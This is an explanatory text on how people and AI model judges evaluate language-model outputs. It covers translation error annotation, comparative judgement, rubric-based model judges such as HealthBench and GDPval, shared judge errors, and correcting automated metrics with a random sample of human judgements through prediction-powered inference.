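Companies also use these human marks to build automated metrics. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained one of Google's metrics on MQM scores and older 0-to-100 ratings. They call human evaluation the most reliable method, but say it is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model when new ones come out each month.

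### Several translations on one screen

An annotator who sees one translation at a time may mark a mistake in one system's output and miss the same mistake in another's. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators apply MQM to two translations side by side. When both translations contained the same error, the rate at which annotators marked it in both was 27 per cent when they saw the translations separately and 68 per cent side by side for Chinese-English, and 45 and 79 per cent for English-German.

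Agreement between annotators on which translation was better also rose but stayed low. Song and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of judges. Alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese-English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English-German. The annotators had done the separate ratings a year earlier, so extra experience may explain part of the gain.

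*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended Error Span Annotation in the same way. Annotators see several translations of a document at once, highlight the errors in each and give each a mark from 0 to 100. Written descriptions explain what the marks mean. For example, a translation marked from 45 to 60 conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. Professional translators used the method on English-Japanese translations by nine machine systems and one human.

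With three translations on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average gap between two annotators' marks for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. A fourth translation brought no further improvement. Annotators were faster partly because they highlighted fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The time per highlighted error fell by only 13 per cent.

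Neighbouring translations could also distort the marks, because a good translation might make the one beside it look worse. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger neighbour lowered a translation's mark by about half a point on average. That effect is small, but good systems now differ by small amounts too. With three translations on the screen, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.2, another system called Algharb 82.6 and the professional human translator 81.3. The researchers assign neighbours at random so that no system regularly appears beside the strongest ones.

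### Parts first, verdict last

Error Span Annotation makes people record details before they give an overall mark. Psychologists recommend the same order for decisions that have nothing to do with language. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, call their version the mediating assessments protocol and apply it to choices such as whether to buy a competitor. It has three rules:

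1. Before looking at the options, decide on a handful of qualities that matter.
2. Score each quality separately, on the evidence for that quality alone.
3. Do not discuss the overall verdict until all the scores are in, unless a fact turns up that settles the matter.

The rules are meant to counter the effect of early impressions on later judgements. An interviewer who likes a candidate in the first few minutes tends to ask questions that confirm that impression and to interpret later answers more favourably. Similarly, an assessor who likes reply C's friendly tone may be less inclined to check whether the 60-day rule exists.

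The main evidence comes from job interviews. In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli army, found that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had interviewers score six traits separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the earlier overall ratings. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

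Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights for the separate scores because, they say, executives reject such formulas and an experienced person can notice how the qualities interact. They do recommend first checking any quality that could disqualify an option on its own. The shop could start by asking whether every statement in a reply is true, which would rule out reply C. Assessors would then score replies A and B for clarity and for fidelity to the policy's purpose before giving either an overall mark.

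The army result supports using a late overall judgement alongside the average, but not instead of it. There is little evidence for the full protocol in business. The article describes a venture capital firm whose members believe the protocol improved several investments, and says measurable effects will take years to appear.

### Choosing the better of two

Comparative judgement gives people a much simpler task, which is to read two pieces of work and say which is better. Each piece appears in many pairs, usually with different judges, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into scores, as it can for votes on chatbots. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people are better at comparing things than at rating them in isolation. Today it is mainly used to mark schoolwork. In *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments*,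 the provider No More Marking reports using it on nearly two million pieces of writing in six years.

The usual alternative in English exams is analytic marking, where examiners give separate marks for different aspects of an essay. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) describes a scheme with one set of marks for communication and organisation and another for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation. Comparative judgement is holistic, meaning judges respond to the essay as a whole. The study's instructions tell judges not to re-mark the essays and say that "gut reaction/instinct is fine". Supporters of holistic marking believe that writing quality is more than the sum of features an examiner can count.

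Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, asked why comparative judgement works. They used 150 essays from an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Sixteen judges had compared the essays in random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. The resulting scores correlated better with the pupils' other English results than one examiner's marks did.

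Seventeen other examiners had also marked every essay in the traditional way, and Benton and Gallacher used their marks to simulate the comparisons. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they counted the one that a particular examiner had marked higher as the winner. Scores from these simulated comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as scores from the real ones. The advantage therefore came from collecting many opinions on each essay and combining them statistically, and direct comparison added little.

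Gathering those extra opinions takes longer than having one examiner mark each essay. Marking an essay took roughly 7 minutes. A comparison took only 3.5 minutes on average, but each essay was compared 13 times. Since each comparison covered two essays, the method used about 23 minutes of judges' time per essay, more than three times as much as marking took.

Some versions save time by using earlier verdicts to choose the next pairs, but this can make the results look more reliable than they are. In the same data, an adaptive version of this kind had a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs, but its scores predicted the pupils' other results less well.

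A drawback of comparative judgement for the shop is that it shows which reply is better, but not whether the better one is fit to send. If the model had produced only replies A and C, a judge would have to prefer one of them, even though the shop should send neither.

### Separate criteria or the whole

Song and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their annotators marked errors in pairs of translations, and also judged the same pairs by saying which translation was better or that the two were about equal. Annotators agreed more when they marked errors for English-German (an alpha of 0.36 against 0.24), but there was almost no difference for Chinese-English (0.25 against 0.24). The researchers suggest that a person choosing between whole translations must weigh accuracy against style, and that people do this differently. For ranking systems, however, the simple choice did nearly as well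 as marking errors. It put the better system first in nine of the ten pairs of systems on which both forms of MQM agreed, and the difference in the tenth was small enough to be chance. It also cost about a third less than ordinary MQM.

Time matters in this comparison because an organisation can use the time it saves to add more judges. Walland and Benton cite earlier research in which several holistic markers together could be more reliable than a single analytic one. They also devised a compromise called levels-only marking, in which examiners still judge each aspect of an essay against written descriptions but choose only a level, not an exact mark within it.

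The shop could choose between two versions of its assistant by showing assessors pairs of replies and collecting many quick verdicts. But it needs assessors to record specific faults if it wants to find out why one version does worse, or whether a particular reply is safe to send.

A written procedure can also guide a language model. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*, had language models imitate MQM by listing the major and minor errors in a translation and then counting them. GPT-3.5 ranked 86.5 per cent of pairs of translation systems in the same order as human MQM annotators when it gave a score directly, and 91.2 per cent when it listed the errors first.

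## The case for written rubrics applied by a model

Some evaluators would organise most judging the way Lu and colleagues tried. Experts would decide once what a good reply contains and how many points each part is worth, and a model would check every reply against that rubric.

Supporters argue that having a model apply a written rubric makes the best use of scarce expertise. A shop's most experienced staff might spend two days agreeing on a rubric for refund emails, and a model could then apply it to every email the shop sends and give a reason for each lost point.

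A model can also cover far more material than a panel. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used a model judge to check 48,540 simulated conversations for behaviours such as supporting a user's own learning. In the cases that experts reviewed, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3 per cent of the time (kappa = 0.667).

### From criterion to total

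A model judge is an ordinary language model with a special prompt. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes such a prompt in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, for a test of long office projects. The prompt contains the task, one criterion and the submitted work. The judge must use only evidence from the submission, pass the work only if it fully satisfies the criterion, and give no partial credit. The judge returns pass or fail with a short explanation, and a program combines the verdicts.

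A rubric for the customer on day 34 might look like this:

| Criterion | Points if met | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer whether she will get a refund | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains that the shop wants customers to have a month with the product | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Tells her what to do next | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| States a rule that the shop does not have | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
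| **Total out of 10** | | **4** | **8** | **−4** |

The maximum is 10 because penalties do not count towards it. The judge can apply the last criterion only if its prompt includes the shop's real returns policy. Artificial Analysis' judge similarly never receives the documents that a submission cites, so its prompt limits it to checking that citations are present, specific and well formed.

As with a weighted average, a reply's strengths can make up for an invented rule. If the penalty were only 3 points, a reply that invented a rule but met all three positive criteria would still score 7 out of 10. Some benchmarks use stricter rules for this reason. In Artificial Analysis' version of GDP.pdf, which tests answers about long documents, an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis' legal benchmark also gives zero to any work with a material hallucination (a significant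 invented claim). Penalties can matter in an ordinary sum too. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two medical benchmarks in which penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

A model can judge each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. Separate requests should stop the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, a bias psychologists call the halo effect in human raters, but a rubric with 11 criteria then needs 11 requests for each reply.

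Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both methods with three inexpensive language models on criteria from seven benchmarks that people had already labelled. They compared these judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. The language models cost at least 16 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. Changing from separate criteria to whole rubrics altered the figures but none of the main conclusions. This is only weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, since the study was mainly meant to compare judges.

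Neither method is expensive compared with human evaluation. The researchers' figures imply that 5,003 separate verdicts cost about $2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and about $20 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test replies to health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by language models. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. They cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and adherence to instructions. A criterion might require a particular fact or penalise unnecessary jargon.

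Each HealthBench criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that a reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets, compared with the maximum possible. GPT-4.1 judges the reply against each criterion in a separate request.

OpenAI tested the judge by comparing it with physicians on 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that the physicians gave 60,896 grades. The comparison used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician shared with the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gave. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way. Suppose physicians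 consider a criterion met in 80 per cent of replies. A judge that always says "met" agrees with them 80 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.44 because its F1 for "not met" is zero.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 sampled items and got 0.707. OpenAI concluded that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but later studies conflict with one another on this. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored each physician against colleagues who had graded the same reply and got 0.672, compared with 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, an open model. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, found the opposite on 52 of the original cases, with 0.728 for physicians and at most 0.674 for model judges. The *MeditronFO* result deserves more weight because it covers 3,671 conversations. Even so, a model that agrees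 with physicians as well as they agree with one another will still disagree with them fairly often.

The test also left out most of the rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* graded Google's AI-written search summaries with HealthBench's criteria, 85 per cent of which were each specific to a single conversation. GPT-4.1 may not judge these as well as it judges the 34 shared criteria. Scores can also depend on the judge, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has graded them, and does not compare its results with published ones.

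HealthBench now has several successors. HealthBench Professional contains 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. According to *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, by the healthcare software company Corti, at least three physicians wrote and settled the criteria for each case over three rounds. *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts its reported scores for length, because the length of a reply can influence an automated judge. *ClinConsensus* covers 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, and replaces the summed score with a threshold, so a reply must cover enough of the rubric to count as adequate. OpenAI has also collected rubrics from the public in its CoVal project, and warns that these can be incomplete or ambiguous.

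### Expert comparisons in GDPval

Experts writing a rubric must say in advance what good work contains. That is harder for a stage plan or a set of accounts, where structure and style matter as well as correctness. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 such tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts from the same occupation were given the request and any reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

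The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human professional's work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. It did particularly well on layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, but the overall win rate does not show this difference. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues then trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. They counted identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie against a win as half, and opposite winners as none. By this measure, agreement was 70.8 per cent between experts and 65.7 per cent between the grader and experts. Picking winners at random would give 50 per cent. The grader exceeded that by 15.7 percentage points, about three quarters of the experts' margin of 20.8 points.

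The grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models. The researchers link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or a programming language the grader couldn't run. They recommend human comparison and do not consider the grader "a full substitute" for experts.

A 2026 successor, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses model judges anyway. They compare responses to the 220 tasks in blind pairs, and the benchmark converts the results into ratings, much as Chatbot Arena does with votes. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis replaced its single judge with a rotating panel of three in June 2026 to limit the influence of any one judge. Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and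 Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about ±26 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance.

### A test for replacing annotators

The shop can't tell from any of these agreement figures whether its judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that there is no established F1 score at which a model may replace people. They propose a test with a yes-or-no result, which requires at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

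1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna, and use the other annotators' labels as the standard.
2. For each item, see whether Anna's label or the model's is closer to that standard. A tie counts in favour of both.
3. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as Anna, and how often Anna did at least as well as the model.
4. Subtract an allowance from Anna's figure to reflect the money and time that the model saves. Then test whether the model's figure is higher than the remainder by more than chance would explain.
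5. Repeat this with each annotator left out. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Anna and the model tie on 76 of 100 replies, Anna is closer on 14 and the model is closer on 10. Anna did at least as well as the model on 90 per cent of replies, and the model did at least as well as Anna on 86 per cent. The model loses if there is no allowance, but an allowance of 15 percentage points means it has to beat 75 per cent rather than 90. It then wins, because its shortfall of 4 points is more than two standard errors below the allowance.

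If the model passes, researchers can use its labels for that task in place of further human ones. The model may still be slightly worse than the human annotators, because the allowance lets such a model pass. The size of the allowance depends on a judgement about costs, and Calderon and colleagues make it larger when the annotators are experts. A pass, like a high correlation, means little if the human labels are not valid.

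The researchers tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine, at least one combination of model and technique passed. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, since up to 24 combinations could pass on each dataset. The shop would have to test the model and prompt it meant to use.

### Overall quality and particular criteria

Most researchers do not check their judges this carefully. Among the 3,334 papers that Yang and colleagues reviewed, the share using model judges rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell to 43 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used a model judge, compared it with people. Over the whole period, 179 papers used both methods without comparing them, although about three quarters of these had measured at least one criterion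 both ways.

In papers that did report a comparison between model judges and people, agreement depended on the criterion. Yang and colleagues had people extract the figures from 70 papers. Model judges' scores had moderately high median correlations with people's scores for overall quality, but the medians for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4, with large differences between studies. The judges' ratings of how useful a text was for its task also failed to match people's. This is a problem for the shop, which wants to know about usefulness and clarity and has little use for an overall score.

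Defenders can reply that model judges have not simply replaced human evaluators. Yang and colleagues found that papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one, after allowing for year, task and conference. A correlation of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same texts. Even two groups of professional MQM annotators correlated at only 0.28 on individual segments.

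### Judges that agree with one another

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Three people and five models rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Model with model | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
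| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the models agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58 and 66 per cent as much as people agreed with one another. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. If so, averaging several judges will not correct this, because averaging cancels only errors that the judges do not share. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combined judges moved towards the models' common view, not people's. In a separate set of health answers, rated for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, the average correlation between a model's ratings and the human ratings was just 0.09.

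The five judges in the table include older models such as GPT-4, but Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern with models from 2026. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On HelpSteer2, the set of replies rated for helpfulness and four other qualities, the judges' average kappa was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. The three language models matched the human mark exactly between 39 and 55 per cent of the time. Giving every reply the same marks would have matched it 60 per cent of the time.

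The judges also made the same mistakes. When one of the decision models, Jev, was wrong but highly confident, the language models gave the same answer 96 per cent of the time, while independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies made these errors too. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that three small judges agreed exactly on 72 to 77 per cent of GDPval comparisons. The human experts in the original study agreed slightly less often, even by a more lenient measure, but the two studies judged different work, so the comparison is rough. Artificial Analysis sensibly uses judges from three companies, partly to reduce favouritism towards a judge's own model family, but a mixed panel offers little protection against errors that all three make.

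Defenders can reasonably reply that a human label usually averages a few people's marks and so contains some of their random errors. Judges that all measured quality well would then agree with one another more than with the labels. Rao and Callison-Burch accept that this could explain part of their result. Six of their datasets had several human ratings for each item, and on four of these the judges agreed with the labels better than one human rater agreed with the rest. The judges had a slightly easier target, because their labels averaged one more rating. On the essays by learners of English, however, the judges did far worse than a human rater, scoring 0.18 against 0.50.

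The pattern could also come from conventions that nobody wrote into the rubric. On six of seven datasets, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did. If people treat 4 out of 5 as the normal mark for a decent reply and the rubric doesn't include this convention, a model can't apply it.

The results for task quality support the defenders more directly. On that criterion, judges checked whether an answer met requirements they could verify, and the models reached 88 per cent of the human level of agreement. The best single judge came as close to the human ratings as a person did. A supporter of rubrics would conclude that the shop should replace "is the reply clear?" with checks such as "does the reply give the deadline for returning the product?" Such checks make the judging more reliable, but a reply that passes them all could still be unclear to the customer.

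### Judging research proposals

Some judgements are hard to divide in this way. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

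With only 92 pairs, the test is small. A judge guessing at random would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 out of 100 such tests, so a score slightly below half doesn't prove that newer models have become worse. But this also means that the best model's 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. The rerun also gives the shop no reason to expect that a newer model will fix a judge that fails today.

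A stronger counterargument is that picking a promising proposal means predicting how the research will turn out, and nobody has a reliable checklist for that. Rubrics are for standards that experts can write down. If the shop's staff can agree on which replies are good but cannot explain why in terms a model can check, they have not yet written a usable rubric.

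## The case for correcting metrics with a sample of human judgements

Model judges make many of the same mistakes, so averaging several judges leaves those mistakes in place. The shop could instead have a model score every reply, have people judge a random sample, and use that sample to measure the model's error and subtract it. Supporters of this approach want automated metrics to reduce human judging rather than replace it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) argues for using metrics this way to compare systems on tasks that have no answer key.

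A high rate of agreement with people does not guarantee that an automated judge will measure a system's pass rate accurately. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge that agrees with people on 85 per cent of replies could still overstate or understate the pass rate by 15 percentage points. If it overstated one system's rate and understated another's, it could rank them in the wrong order even when their true pass rates were almost 30 points apart.

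A judge can even reverse a ranking completely. Suppose it decides for itself whether each customer is owed a refund, and passes a reply that reaches the same decision. If several assistants were right in every case where the judge was right, and also in some where it was wrong, the judge would count those extra correct decisions as errors. The best assistant would then receive the lowest score.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), evaluators usually either treat the judge's verdicts as true or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. Others try to remove a bias they already suspect, such as a preference for long replies, but longer replies may really be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a test on sets of seven answers ranked by GPT-4, where longer answers did tend to rank higher. The method being tested found 58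 per cent of the top two answers without a correction for length, and 52 per cent with one. Comparing the judge with people on a random sample avoids this problem, because nobody has to guess what causes the error.

### Subtracting the judge's error

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, demonstrated it in fields such as astronomy and genomics, where researchers can supplement their measurements with a model's predictions. For 1,000 of the shop's replies, it could work like this:

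1. The model judge marks all 1,000 replies as pass or fail.
2. Assessors mark a random 100 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. On those 100 replies, the judge passes 82 and the assessors pass 74. The judge's pass rate is therefore 8 percentage points too high.
4. On the other 900, the judge passes 80 per cent. Subtracting the 8 points gives an estimate of 72 per cent.

Because the sample is random, the judge's error on it matches its error on the remaining replies, apart from chance. This holds however accurate the judge is. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues requires no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions, although better predictions give narrower confidence intervals.

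The sample the assessors see must be representative of all the replies. If the manager gave them only replies that customers had complained about, the judge's error on those might be quite different from its error on the rest. The judge's verdicts must also be independent of the human sample, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If the shop rewrote the judge's prompt until its verdicts matched the assessors' on the 100 replies, the judge would look more accurate on those replies than it is on others. The shop should adjust the prompt on a separate set of replies.

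The estimate of the judge's error is uncertain because it comes from only 100 replies. With an erratic judge, subtracting that estimate could add more noise than the 900 extra verdicts remove. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge's scores count. At 0, the final estimate uses only the human judgements, and at 1 it applies the full correction described above. The method calculates the weight from the data, so a poor judge does little harm.

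### Comparing two versions

The shop mostly wants to know whether version 2 of its assistant is better than version 1. Both versions can answer the same emails, and for each email the shop can subtract version 1's score from version 2's. Rearranged slightly, the formula that Gao and colleagues use is:

estimated difference = H + λ × (M_rest − M_sample)

H is the average difference in human scores on the emails people judged. M_sample is the average difference in metric scores on the same emails, and M_rest is the same difference on the emails nobody judged.

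For example, people might score version 2 higher by 0.5 points on average. The metric's average score for version 2 is higher by 0.9 points on the judged emails but by only 0.7 on the others, which suggests that the sample happened to suit version 2. With a λ of 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.9) = 0.4.

A biased metric does not bias the estimate. If the metric gave version 2 three extra points for its longer replies, M_sample and M_rest would both rise by three and their difference would stay the same. Whatever the metric's bias, the expected difference between the two averages is zero, because both come from random selections of the same emails. For any fixed λ, the estimate therefore equals the true human difference on average. The metric and the assessors can also use different scales, because λ converts one into the other.

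The benefit of the metric is that it reduces random error. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls by this fraction:

U ÷ (L + U) × ρ²

L is the number of emails that people judged, U is the number scored only by the metric, and ρ is the correlation between the human and metric score differences across emails. Suppose people judge 100 emails, the metric alone scores another 900, and the correlation is 0.6. The variance falls by 0.9 × 0.36, or about 32 per cent. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of judgements, so 100 judgements combined with the metric give the same variance as 100 ÷ 0.676, or about 148, judgements without it.

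Because the formula squares the correlation, a weak metric helps very little:

| Correlation between score differences | Fall in variance | 100 judgements do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.4 | 14% | 117 |
| 0.6 | 32% | 148 |
| 0.8 | 58% | 236 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 369 |

Scoring more emails automatically makes little difference. With a correlation of 0.6 and unlimited extra emails, the 100 judgements would give an estimate about as precise as 156 judgements used alone.

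### Tests on translations

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets from the WMT translation competitions of 2022 to 2024. The human scores came from MQM, Error Span Annotation or overall ratings. Every translation already had a human score, so they could hide most of them and check their estimates against the full set. In each trial they kept the human scores for between 20 and 200 source texts and used only metric scores for 800 others. They ran 1,000 trials for each sample size.

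One of the metrics was GEMBA, which uses a language model to score translations. The 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from its scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30 per cent of the time. With so many scores, the intervals were very narrow, but they were often centred on the wrong value. After correction with human judgements, they contained the true difference about 95 per cent of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the human judgements alone.

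Google's MetricX is a stronger metric, but it was also biased for some pairs of systems. In some cases, a test that used MetricX scores for 880 texts was less likely to detect a real difference than a test that used human scores for 80. A test that combined MetricX and human scores detected differences more often than one that used human scores alone.

The researchers also recommend running both systems on the same texts. Using different texts for each system increased the variance of the corrected estimate by 11 to 167 per cent on average, depending on the dataset.

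Very small samples need a different statistical test. The researchers simulated two equally good systems and applied the standard test, which should wrongly show a difference 5 per cent of the time. With 20 human-judged items, it did so up to 12.3 per cent of the time. The program has to estimate λ and the size of the random error from the same few items, so it can easily underestimate that error.

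A permutation test avoids this by randomly reversing the sign of the human and metric differences for some items, as though the two systems had swapped translations, and recalculating the estimate. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. The test kept false positives at about 5 per cent, although the simulated data met its assumption that differences are symmetrical around their average. It was also less likely to detect real differences, especially in small samples.

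### The saving ratio

Gao and colleagues also propose a measure for choosing between metrics, the prediction-powered saving ratio. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the human score differences and the metric score differences, then average the squares over all pairs. A ratio of 0.4 means an evaluator could get equally precise results with about 40 per cent fewer human judgements, provided the metric also scores a much larger set of texts.

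The table shows the ratio, as a percentage, for the best metric on each dataset and for BLEU, an older metric that counts shared words.

| Dataset | Source texts | Systems | Best metric | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, 2022 | 1,315 | 14 | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English-Russian, 2022 | 1,315 | 15 | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese-English, 2022 | 1,875 | 14 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English-Chinese, 2023 | 1,098 | 15 | 18.6% | 0.3% |
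| Japanese-English, 2023 | 1,120 | 17 | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech-Ukrainian, 2024 | 1,955 | 11 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

These savings are modest. Across all the metrics, the average correlation between score differences was only 0.17 to 0.25, so the 0.6 in the shop's example is optimistic. Current model judges may do better than these metrics, most of which date from 2020 to 2024, but the shop would need to measure the correlation on its own emails.

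A metric can rank systems well and still do little to reduce the number of human judgements needed. On the Chinese-English data, system averages from an older version of COMET had a correlation of 0.97 with those from human scores, but the metric's saving ratio was below 4 per cent. The correction depends on how well the metric scores individual texts, and averaging over many texts hides its errors on each one.

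The ratio predicts actual savings in human judgements. For each metric, the researchers counted how many judgements they needed, with and without the metric, to detect known differences between systems. The correlation between the ratio and the number of judgements saved ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset. Most of the savings came from comparing similar systems, since a few human judgements are enough to tell a good system from a bad one.

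### Noise in the human judgements

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied an earlier form of the same correction to news summaries and answers to questions. They collected 10,000 human judgements and found that the metrics of the time reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7 to 13 per cent.

Those metrics were poor. ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of an answer with a reference, gave low scores to many correct answers that used different words. But even a perfect metric would have helped only to a limited extent, because people disagree about the same text, and their disagreement adds noise to the estimate of the metric's error. Chaganty and colleagues express the limit using γ, the variance due to disagreement between raters divided by the variance due to real differences between texts. With a metric that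 perfectly tracked the average rater, a sample of human judgements would give as precise an estimate as a sample (1 + γ) ÷ γ times as large without the metric.

The noise depended on what the researchers asked people to do with the summaries. The last column applies the formula to their figures.

| What people judged | γ | Most that one judgement could count for |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.23 | 1.8 |
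| Overall quality | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| Redundancy | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Edits needed to improve the summary | 0.36 | 3.8 |

For the last row, people corrected each summary and the researchers measured how much the text had changed. This made the judgements much less noisy but raised the cost per summary from about 15 to 40 cents. The researchers point out that it also changed what the score meant. Reply A, for example, might need no edits.

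### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues prove a further limit that applies even if the human verdicts contain no noise. Suppose each reply either passes or fails, people judge a random sample, and an automated judge agrees with them at least half the time. If that agreement rate is no higher than the evaluated model's true pass rate, no unbiased method can cut the number of human judgements needed for a given precision by more than half, however many replies the automated judge scores.

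If 90 of every 100 replies from the shop's assistant are good and the judge agrees with the assessors on 88 of the 100, the judge might fail seven of the ten bad replies but also nine good ones. Fewer than half of the replies it fails would then be bad. Its verdicts would correlate with the assessors' at about 0.49, so combining them with 100 human judgements would give an estimate at most as precise as one from 132 human judgements alone.

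Agreement by chance does not reduce the number of human judgements needed. A judge that failed one reply in ten at random would agree with the assessors 82 per cent of the time and give the correct pass rate, but the shop would still need just as many human judgements.

The researchers measured how much a model judge could reduce the number of human judgements needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the reduction was less than half in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far smaller than the limit allows. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped, but the reduction was still less than half when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated.

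The limit is less of a problem if judging is easier than doing the task, or if the judge is a stronger model than the assistant. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the assistant, for example, the maximum gain from prediction-powered inference rises from a factor of two to four. A company with a cheap assistant could therefore save more by paying for a better judge, but a developer testing a new model that is better than any available judge could not.

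### One average at a time

The correction applies only to the average. If the judge passes reply C despite its invented 60-day rule, the shop can lower its estimated pass rate to allow for such mistakes, but it still won't know that reply C should have failed. Rare mistakes are also hard to correct for. If one reply in 200 invents a rule, a random sample of 100 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none, so the assessors would probably learn nothing about how often the judge misses invented rules.

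The shop would need a new human sample whenever it changed its assistant. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, so an error measured on version 1 may not apply to version 2.

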